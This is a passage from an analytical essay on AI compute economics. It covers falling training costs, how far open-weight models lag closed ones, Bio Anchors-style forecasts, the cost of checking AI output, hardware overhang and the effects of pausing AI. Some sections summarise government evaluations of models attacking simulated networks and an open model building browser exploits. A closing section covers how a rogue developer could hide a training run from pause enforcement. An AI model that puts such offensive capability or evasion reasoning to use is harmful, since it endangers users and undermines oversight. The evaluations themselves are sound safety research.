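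A sensible forecast for the histories is therefore early 2030, with a range from late 2028 to about 2035. The range is lopsided because a stalled trend could delay the date by many years, while even the fastest trend couldn't bring it forward by more than three.

### Three training budgets

A clinic needs to know only the price of each history. How many companies can build such a system depends on what it costs to train one. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown modelled this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They write the performance p that a developer gets from an investment of i dollars as

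p = f_a( f_h(i) )

The function f_h converts dollars into operations and improves with better hardware. The function f_a converts operations into performance and improves with better algorithms. As both improve, the investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls, so more developers can afford it. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this the access effect. The performance any developer can get from a given investment also rises, which they call the performance effect.

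Two examples show how quickly training costs have fallen. Training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 each year. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million in rented computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

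Suppose a capability would cost $400 million to train today, training costs fall fourfold a year, and three developers keep their budgets constant.

| Yearly training budget | Wait for the capability | What $100 million buys by then, at today's training costs |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 year | $400 million of training |
| $1 million | 4.3 years | $40 billion of training |
| $1,000 | 9.3 years | $40 trillion of training |

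The company with $1 million gets the capability 3.3 years after the laboratory with $100 million. By then the laboratory can train models that would have cost a hundred times as much as the one the company has just matched. With constant budgets, the delay is the same for every new capability:

delay = log(ratio of the budgets) / log(yearly fall in training cost)

This is why Pilz, Heim and Brown expect the largest spenders to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones such as finding ways to break into computers. Smaller developers then acquire those capabilities one after another, which leaves limited time to prepare defences.

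Real budgets change over time, and the largest have grown fastest. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, over 20 times as much as GPT-3. Leading developers have also stopped publishing many of their methods, so smaller ones miss some improvements in algorithms. Both changes lengthen the delay before a capability spreads.

A capability spreads sooner when performance on the task has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now barely improves results and smaller developers can catch up. The same happened with GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. According to RedMonk (2026), a research firm that follows software developers, AI models had effectively solved it within 16 months of GPT-3.5's result in December 2022. By late 2024, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched the 96% scored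 by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

The ceiling can come from how a model is used rather than from the test. A voice control that needs to understand only twenty commands gains nothing from a model that knows rare words. But where people compete directly, even a tiny advantage can remain valuable. Pilz, Heim and Brown give the example of automated trading, where being slightly faster than a rival can be worth a great deal.

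The three-budget example also assumes that everyone has to train their own model. A developer can instead sell access to its model or publish the model's parameters, called weights, for anyone to download. Selling access lets the developer block some misuse. Publishing the weights removes the cost of training for everyone else, and the developer can't take them back.

The hardware to run the model can still be a barrier. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the weights of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla lists 64 or more chips for serving it. Renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in October 2026, and 64 chips at that price would cost about $175 an hour, so most people who download Kimi K3 can't run it. They can instead buy answers from a company that does, or use a smaller model once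 one catches up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models overall within a year or less.

### How far behind open-weight models are

We can use open-weight models to measure how long a capability takes to spread. Researchers usually take a new open-weight model and look up when a closed model, whose weights are private, first scored as high. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind closed models on average, or 8 points on the index. Epoch AI had earlier measured a lag of three months and 7 points.

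Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. The uncertainty interval for Kimi K2.6, 148 to 159, is wider than the average gap between open and closed models, so the average is more informative than the lag of any one model.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in computer-security skills, where a short lag leaves defenders little time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks that a model had to attack from start to finish. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched models released four months earlier on the short tasks. On the main simulated attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got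 as far as a model almost seven months older. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

Two news reports give further estimates. Tom's Hardware reports Mozilla's estimate, which uses data from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* covers the work of Sebastian Raschka, a language-model engineer who compares models on a fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index.

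| What the models had to do | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Many general benchmarks | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Long tasks, completed half the time | 4.4 months | Tom's Hardware |
| Artificial Analysis index | Mostly 2 to 6 months at release | HeadTopics |
| Short computer-security tasks | 4 to 5 months | AISI |
| Simulated attack on a network | Almost 7 months for the best model | AISI |
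| Computer-security index | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

These lags are much shorter than differences in training computation would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP and that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24, about an eleventh as much. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance to a third each year, a developer with an eleventh of the computation should need another 2.2 years to match GPT-5, but Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it in less than six months.

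Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, but the error would have to be very large to explain a six-month lag, which at threefold yearly progress corresponds to a difference of only about 1.7-fold in computation. Some developers probably use their computation better than others, and methods spread when employees change jobs. Smaller developers can also train on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, the White House has accused Chinese companies of doing this without permission. The model by Pilz, Heim and Brown is still right about the direction, since closed models from large spenders keep arriving first, but they lead by months rather than the years one would expect from budgets alone.

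Part of the explanation may be that the tests overstate the abilities of open-weight models. The Decoder reports that a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 at attacking computer systems but was far behind the leading US models. CAISI had already judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at such work than the strongest closed US models. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, points out that standard tests run every model in the same simple set-up, without the coding tools that developers train their models to use. It isn't clear whether this lowers the scores of open or closed models more, but the results may differ from what a programmer sees at work.

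A short lag can also mean a large difference in capability when the leading models are improving quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then scored 60.

Measurements taken on release day make the lag between closed and open-weight models look shorter than it usually is. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the day its weights were released, matched a closed model released 64 days earlier. By 3 December 2026 no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The longer figure is a better estimate of how old the best freely available capability is on an ordinary day.

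The lag suggests that an open-weight model could handle the medical histories four to seven months after the first closed model does. That hardly changes the forecast, because the first open-weight version may also cost far more than $20. AISI also warns that the lag it measured doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

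### Forecasts based on the cost of computation

Researchers have used the same reasoning to forecast when someone will be able to afford to train an AI that can do most human work. The best-known attempt is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, which estimated how much computation the training would need, mostly by comparison with the human brain, and how much a developer could afford each year.

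Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* breaks the affordable amount into three factors that multiply:

effective computation = dollars spent × operations per dollar × improvement in algorithms since 2020

Cotra assumed that operations per dollar would double every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold gain by 2100. Spending could eventually reach 1% of the largest country's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, also up to a limit. These assumptions gave a median date in the early 2050s.

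Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) checks these assumptions against later data. Cotra's growth rates, and those of a later model by Tom Davidson, implied that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year. Using figures from Epoch AI, John Crox found that it had grown 10.7-fold a year. The forecasts were nearly right about spending and hardware prices but too low for algorithmic improvement, which was about 200% a year rather than 30%.

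By the gap formula, 10.7-fold growth crosses a given gap in 54% of the time that 3.6-fold growth takes. Cotra's 33 years would shrink to about 18. Correcting only the algorithms would give about 20, so that one input accounts for most of the difference. (This is rough, since Cotra's rates level off and these don't.)

Cotra had acknowledged this weakness, writing that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her model. She relied mainly on the 44-fold improvement in image recognition that Epoch AI later used for its limit on training runs, which means the computation needed halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress towards human-level AI because researchers could test their methods directly on the narrow image recognition task, but not yet on human-level AI. Her argument was reasonable, but large language models improved faster than image recognition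 had.

Critics noticed the problem early. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the forecast mostly restated an assumption that hardware would keep improving, and mentioned in passing that the figure for algorithms rested on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, objected that the model used fixed values for hardware prices and algorithms instead of ranges. His objection applies to any forecast made with the formula in this section. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of a date as early as the current median forecast, and wider ranges for the rates would have raised that chance.

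Eliezer Yudkowsky, another critic, distrusted the comparison with brains and expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten answers that no such change has happened and that progress has been smooth enough to measure in effective computation. That is a fair defense of the forecast's growth rates, but nobody can yet check its estimate of how much computation human-level AI needs, because nobody has built it.

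Davidson's model starts later, from AI that could automate 20% of economic tasks, and estimates the time until AI could automate all of them. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, put the gap between these two levels at about 3.5 orders of magnitude of effective computation, or roughly 3,000-fold. He expected progress of 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, partly because AI would speed up research on chips and algorithms, so he estimated that closing the gap would take about three years. His estimates ranged from six months under his most aggressive assumptions to 16 years under his cautious ones.

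A forecast based on chip prices alone would have missed nearly all of the growth in effective computation in the largest training runs. By Davidson's figures, that computation grew tenfold a year over the previous decade. More spending contributed a factor of about 3.2, better algorithms 2.5 and cheaper computation 1.3.

Davidson gave little attention to the cost of using the finished AI. His *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that running something like a human brain would cost about $10 an hour, less than many people earn. This assumes that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, and uses a rental price of $1 an hour for a chip capable of 10^14. He acknowledged that heavy demand could raise chip prices and that the first AI to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run.

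Both have happened since. Chip rents rose in 2026, and o3-preview cost far more per puzzle than a person. But a better model that cost less than a person followed within about 14 months, so a forecast that ignored the cost of use would have been wrong by a little over a year, which is small compared with the errors in the growth rates.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median date to 2040, and Crox's corrected figures put Davidson's median at 2030. Cotra's shorter-term forecasts have erred in the same direction. She published predictions for 2026 on 14 January that year, and within a few months wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that those for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

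### Why cheap capabilities may go unused

Davidson's slides list the assumption that people deploy AI as soon as developers have built it. This matters for everyone who forecasts from prices, because a company may go years without using a capability it could easily afford.

DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight reasoning model, was far cheaper than its closed rivals when it appeared in January 2025. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used it for economically valuable work, which is surely exaggerated. They contrast it with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which they consider good enough for much of the programming that companies pay Anthropic for. RedMonk similarly dates the first "good enough" closed models to November 2025 and the first open-weight ones to April 2026, or July at the latest, according to @IT. Step 1 of the procedure would have ruled out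 R1 despite its low price, because it fell short of the standard.

Quality explains only part of the difference. Mozilla's July 2026 report found that open-weight models performed similarly to closed ones on many tests, yet 73% of large companies had adopted closed models and 57% had adopted open ones. Business Standard explains that a company running an open-weight model must handle its own hardware, security, updates and legal compliance. For many companies, those costs outweigh a lower price per token.

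These percentages count a company that uses AI once a week the same as one that depends on it, and many companies use both open and closed models. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has called the report partly advocacy. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach hundreds of models, eight of the ten most-used models by number of tokens in August 2026 were open-weight. But closed models had earned 96% of the revenue between May and September 2025, according to the Linux Foundation. These figures cover different periods and don't show how revenue was split in 2026, but they suggest that people move routine work to cheap models sooner than work for which they will pay a high price.

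Another reason to stay with an expensive model or a person is that a cheaper model's results may be unreliable. @IT reports that closed models still invent facts less often than open ones. In AISI's simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger closed model up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. Even occasional failures make long tasks unreliable. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, a 32-step task succeeds only 19% of the time.

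Cheaper computation can fix some of this by making checks and repeated attempts affordable. Suppose that after each step a checker detects any failure and the system tries that step once more. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the whole task succeeds 92% of the time. Apart from the checking, this adds little computation, because the system repeats only about one step in twenty.

On tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the money for one Opus run would buy 44 DeepSeek runs. If DeepSeek solved a harder task one time in ten, 44 independent attempts would give it a 99% chance of at least one success. The real chance would be lower, because harder tasks take more tokens, so the same money buys fewer attempts, and because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes.

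Someone has to recognise the success, though, and that cost may not fall:

cost per usable result = (cost of a run + cost of a check) / success rate

In the earlier example of medical histories, if four in five are correct and a doctor's check costs $60, each usable history costs $100 when the AI costs $20 per history. If the AI's price then falls a hundredfold to 20 cents, a usable history still costs about $75, so the clinic saves only a quarter. The cost of checking limits the saving, just as sequential steps limit the speedup from parallel computing.

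If a second AI could check each history for $1 and pass only one in ten to the doctor, a usable history would cost about $9. This is the best answer to the objection, but it depends on the second AI detecting the errors that matter. Two models trained on similar data may miss the same wrong dosage. A forecast for the clinics therefore needs a separate estimate of when automatic checking will be good enough, since that can't be inferred from a trend in token prices.

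Some tasks have results that are easy to check, and the people doing them don't always need a company's approval. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six versions of Firefox from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each cost roughly $1,000. An attacker can test an attack by running it, and needs only one that works.

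## How many copies could run at once, and what a pause would change

The forecasts so far have been about a system that works but costs too much. In a hardware overhang, the chips exist before the software, so whoever finishes the software can immediately run many copies of it.

### From one training run to many copies

Training needs far more hardware than use because a model learns from much more text than a single copy will write. Each token also takes about three times as much computation in training. Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 120 days. The chips process 2.9 million tokens per second, and after training the same chips could generate about 8.7 million. At 100 tokens per second each, they could run 87,000 copies. In general,

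copies = 3 × training tokens / (training time in seconds × tokens per second per copy)

The size of the model cancels out, because a larger model makes training and use more expensive in the same proportion.

The estimate can also start from the chips. Take 250,000 chips that each deliver 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, half the peak speed of the imaginary chip in the opening section. Let the model need 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, which at 2 FLOP per parameter means 200 billion parameters. Then

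250,000 × 4 × 10^14 / (4 × 10^11) = 250 million tokens per second

That is enough for 2.5 million copies at 100 tokens per second, or ten per chip. The training run in the first example would have needed about 8,700 of these chips, so this developer has enough hardware to run 29 times as many copies.

Fleets of roughly this size exist. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the statistician William Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. A million copies of the example model could run on 100,000 chips.

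### Why the real number is lower

The calculation includes only the limit on arithmetic, but memory usually runs out first. At one byte per parameter, the model fills 200 gigabytes, so a developer has to spread it over several 80-gigabyte chips. A group of eight has 640 gigabytes, which leaves 440 for the copies' key-value caches. If each copy is an agent with a 26-gigabyte cache, as in the earlier example of long agent sessions, the group has room for 16 copies instead of 80. That cache size is probably too small for a model this large.

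Those copies would also be slower. To write one token for each of them, the group of chips has to read the parameters and all 16 caches, 619 gigabytes in total. At 2 trillion bytes per second per chip, this takes 39 milliseconds, so each copy writes 26 tokens per second. The fleet would run 500,000 copies and produce about 13 million tokens per second, a twentieth of the arithmetic limit. Chips with more memory would raise that total, but the estimate leaves out the time chips spend exchanging results, which would lower it.

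Heavy reasoning reduces how much work the copies can do. If a system must make 1,024 attempts at each problem to reach the required standard, as o3-preview did for its best score, 2.5 million copies can work on only about 2,400 problems at once. Ord, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, similarly expects that heavy use of inference after release would reduce the impact of the first human-level models.

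Copies that do AI research would also compete with their own experiments for chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that soon after AI can do all of this research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Forethought names two obstacles, the limited number of chips for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model, but thinks better algorithms could ease both. It also estimates that the computation needed to run a language model halves about every six months. At that rate, the same chips could run four times as many copies after a year.

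### Early and late arrival

The amount of spare hardware depends on what delays the software. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines an argument from Moravec and others. They argued that computers more powerful than the human brain would become cheap within decades and that human-level software would follow within two more decades, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060.

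Critics usually attack the second step, since having fast hardware doesn't mean anyone knows how to write the program. Sandberg takes this objection seriously in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of the talk he and Carl Shulman gave. Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much. Sandberg suggests that progress may depend on rare ideas and on experiments that have to happen one after another, so ten thousand people working for a year probably can't replace a thousand working for ten years.

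Shulman and Sandberg ask how much hardware will be available when the first human-level AI appears. If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers will build the AI as soon as they can afford a large enough computer. They will have little computing power left for more copies, so further progress will have to wait for better hardware. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will keep improving for years after it is good enough, and the first working program can immediately be run as many copies or at much higher speed. Sandberg concludes that an early arrival would be slower and more predictable, and that a late but smooth arrival is hard to argue for coherently.

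With a doubling time of d, a delay of L years multiplies the number of copies that the same budget can run by

2^(L/d)

If price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, a ten-year delay means 59 times as many copies and a twenty-year delay about 3,500 times.

The argument is probably right that a later arrival would be more abrupt, but it understates how abrupt an early one could be. It assumes that the first AI would need nearly all of its developers' hardware just to run. With current methods, training takes that much hardware but running a copy takes far less, so a developer that trains the model as soon as it has enough hardware may still be able to run tens of thousands of copies. If better algorithms keep increasing that number, as Forethought expects, progress wouldn't have to wait for new chips.

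Even if powerful AI arrives early, it could spread slowly if each copy needs a great deal of computation to run. AI Impacts contrasts a hardware overhang with this case, in which the first powerful AI is expensive and therefore rare. If each copy needed 1,000 chips, the fleet of 250,000 chips could run only 250 copies. If the computation per copy then fell tenfold a year, the same fleet could run 2.5 million copies after four years. Governments and researchers would have those four years to study the system while few people could use it, whereas in a hardware overhang millions of copies could be running within days.

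### The case that a pause makes progress jump

Delaying AI software on purpose could be dangerous if hardware keeps improving in the meantime. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* explains this objection in its account of a debate about pausing AI. A six-month pause might slightly slow progress in algorithms but would not slow progress in hardware at all. When the pause ended, companies would start using six months of hardware improvements at once, and AI would improve in one jump. Gradual progress seems safer because developers can find and fix problems in simpler systems first.

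The objection depends on chip production continuing during the pause. If budgets stay constant and the computation a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years, the largest affordable training run grows by 23% in six months and about eightfold in five years. If the largest clusters instead keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the largest run grows 1.6-fold in six months and about a hundredfold in five years.

These figures are much lower than some in the debate. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argued that a shortage of hardware was strong evidence against a sharp jump after a pause. A reply imagined a three-year pause in which Nvidia released three generations of chips, each four times as fast as the last, so that the same money would buy 64 times as much computation. At Epoch AI's rate, the same money would buy about 3.4 times as much. The reply is right that a shortage today doesn't prevent hardware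 from accumulating later, but it greatly overestimates how much would accumulate.

A ban on training would also reduce demand for chips. Invesco's *Are we slowing down AI progress?* identifies better models and wider adoption as the two main sources of growth in demand for AI computing, and warns that a slowdown would threaten the first. Invesco still expects the investment boom to continue, but as an asset manager it is not a neutral judge. Chip production would probably continue under a ban, but more slowly than without one.

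Algorithms might keep improving during a pause, or most of the improvement might come only after it ends. If their efficiency triples every year, then after five years one FLOP will accomplish as much as 243 did at the start. But Gundlach's group found that most of the past gain appears only in large models, which researchers couldn't train during a pause.

| What continues during a five-year ban on large training runs | Growth in effective computation for the largest run |
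|---|---|
| Neither chips for training nor algorithms | None |
| Price-performance, with constant budgets | 8-fold |
| Growth of the largest clusters | 100-fold |
| Growth of the largest clusters and of algorithms | 24,000-fold |

Developers would get this growth in a jump only if they could use it all at once. In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts' Stein-Perlman compares two simple models. In one, a paused laboratory quickly catches up to where it would have been without the pause. In the other, it resumes at its old rate and stays behind by the length of the pause. He expects the truth to lie between them. To find out where, he asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model of the same size would have been if someone had trained it in 2018. If it would have been much weaker, developers need years of intermediate work as well as computation, and they couldn't catch up at once.

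Even a complete catch-up wouldn't by itself make the pause harmful, because the world would get the same AI no sooner than it would have without the pause. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that people confuse the claim that a pause does net harm with the claim that it helps less than expected. To show net harm, an opponent has to argue that the time lost with advanced systems is worth more than the time gained before they arrive. That is plausible for safety research that requires studying advanced models, but much less so for passing laws or securing data centres, which people can do during the pause.

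The number of copies affects this comparison too. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats unused investment, better hardware and better software as separate reserves that developers can draw on later. It finds that if powerful AI is close, pausing improvements in software efficiency can make the later advance much faster, partly because developers could run more automated researchers at the start. It suggests work that narrows the gap between the computation needed for training and for inference, such as programs that get more out of an existing model by running it more. Such systems would need more computation per copy, so fewer could run when they first appeared.

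### Precedents in other technologies

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for other technologies that had jumped ahead after a pause. He went through several hundred graphs from 21 case studies and a database of 135 technologies. He wanted cases where something external, such as a war or a law, had stopped progress while an important input kept improving.

The closest match was the land speed record. World War II stopped progress in 1939, and apart from one record in 1947, progress did not resume until 1963. Jet engines had improved greatly in the meantime, and once private buyers could get them, the record rose very quickly for two years. The cars still did not quite reach the old trend, and progress stopped again. The record also attracted little money, so people working on a more valuable technology might have adopted jet engines sooner.

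Optical cables showed a clearer pause and catch-up, but the cause was technical. One generation needed three design changes at once, where most had needed one. Heninger found no usable cost data for alcohol, which the United States banned from 1920 to 1933. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

He concluded that AI would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. After scientists suspended recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, for example, strict guidelines replaced the suspension. A ban can also drive away investors and, more slowly, researchers. AI is also a large part of the market for graphics chips, whereas the record-breaking cars had no effect on demand for jet engines.

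A reader on LessWrong, replying to AI Impacts, proposed the treaty that limited warships after the Washington Naval Conference as an example of an overhang. Few countries built battleships while it was in force, but aircraft kept improving. When the United States rearmed, its fleet of aircraft carriers grew more than eightfold during the war, counting each small escort carrier as 0.3 of a full-sized one. Heninger checked the total tonnage of several navies and found a similar pattern for the United States and perhaps Italy, but a naval historian convinced him that the data were unreliable. Another reader objected that the United States would have built many carriers in any war with Japan. That objection seems decisive, because the war explains the sudden growth without the treaty.

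Readers also disputed Heninger's comparison with nuclear power. He noted that its supporters expect lighter regulation to make reactors perhaps ten times cheaper, whereas continuing the 1960s trend would make them a million times cheaper. One reader replied that engineers had designed better reactors, but companies mostly hadn't built them. The industry would need time to retrain workers and rebuild factories, but could then grow faster than before. This seems a reasonable model for AI if laboratories lose staff during a long ban.

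The hundreds of graphs are weaker evidence than they seem, because few of the technologies had been through an external pause. A reply on the AI Impacts blog also points out that progress in most technologies is limited by research on the technology itself, while progress in AI may depend mainly on computation, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

The history of robotics partly supports that reply. Roboticists' computers hardly got faster until about 1990, yet robots that could cross a room at walking pace arrived only about three years later than a steady doubling in computer speed from 1979 would have predicted. But tight budgets caused the stall, and researchers were free to improve their programs throughout. This history therefore shows that a field can catch up after a hardware shortage, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen after a ban on research.

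### The pauses and proposals of 2026

Rodriguez (2026) recounts in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to improve security and run more safety tests on Astra. If the largest cluster grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows about 5% in three weeks, so the jump would have been too small to notice even if every premise of the objection held. OpenAI's competitors also kept training their models. Rodriguez worries that each week a company holds back, a rival can release a better model and win over the company's customers, investors and researchers.

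In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith also distinguishes restraint by one developer from restraint by all. A leading developer can slow down alone, but only until its rivals catch up. He lists overhangs among the possible downsides of restraint, because society might not have adapted to the accumulated progress.

The calls for a general slowdown were more ambitious. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked companies to slow down and proposed outside safety reviewers, common industry standards and eventually global agreements. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that the plan would include strict limits on chip exports. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had already signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace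 of AI development.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, a response to that letter, AI Futures Project raises the overhang objection. It warns that an international agreement could leave large amounts of computation unused for AI development, which it calls "dry tinder", and that progress could be very fast if the agreement collapsed. It considers this less important for a pause by the United States alone, which it thinks could last about a year before China caught up. That seems right, since the largest clusters would grow only about 2.5-fold in a year, compared with a hundredfold over five years.

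One proposal from AI Futures Project would make companies use all their computation to serve customers, which would stop them from training new models. The chips would stay busy and profitable, but companies could switch them back to training when the rule ended. AI Futures Project also concedes that companies might generate training data beforehand and that researchers would keep making inference more efficient. Hardware and some algorithmic progress would therefore build up during such a pause.

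Other proposals would let training continue but make companies wait longer before releasing finished models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes such rules from limits on computation. During the delay, developers would keep improving their models in private, so the public could face a sudden advance even if no hardware had gone unused. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. A slowdown in one country could therefore slow its rivals too.

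Limits on chips address the objection most directly, because they stop hardware for training from accumulating. In 2010, Sandberg raised the possibility of deliberately slowing Moore's law, but asked who would want to. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed something close to it, a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article in Mint by members of the group, says governments would then phase out the old chips so that nobody could use them to restart the race.

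When such a pause ended, developers would have less hardware for training than at the start, and would have to wait for factories to make more. But there would be many more inference-only chips. If manufacturers had built the parameters of one model into each chip, those chips couldn't run a new model. According to Nautilus, the chips could also be designed to accept any model that had passed certain safety standards. In that case, developers could run an enormous number of copies of a newly approved model on its first day. The pause would have prevented a jump in training but created a hardware overhang for inference.

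Enforcement would be easiest at the chip factories. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments can track new chips much more easily than chips already sold, because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones. A training run as large as Astra's would also be hard to hide.

Better algorithms could make it easier to hide a training run during a pause. Carlsmith calculates that if algorithms halve the computation needed every eight months, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computation could match a paused leader in a little over two years. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a run that took 100,000 chips in 2026 would take about 400 after five years and fewer than two after ten. Progress would probably be slower if nobody could run large experiments, and the researchers who proposed the hardwired pause acknowledge that its length depends on gains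 in training efficiency. But those gains would have to slow drastically for a pause to last ten years, because two hidden chips would be far harder for governments to find than 100,000.
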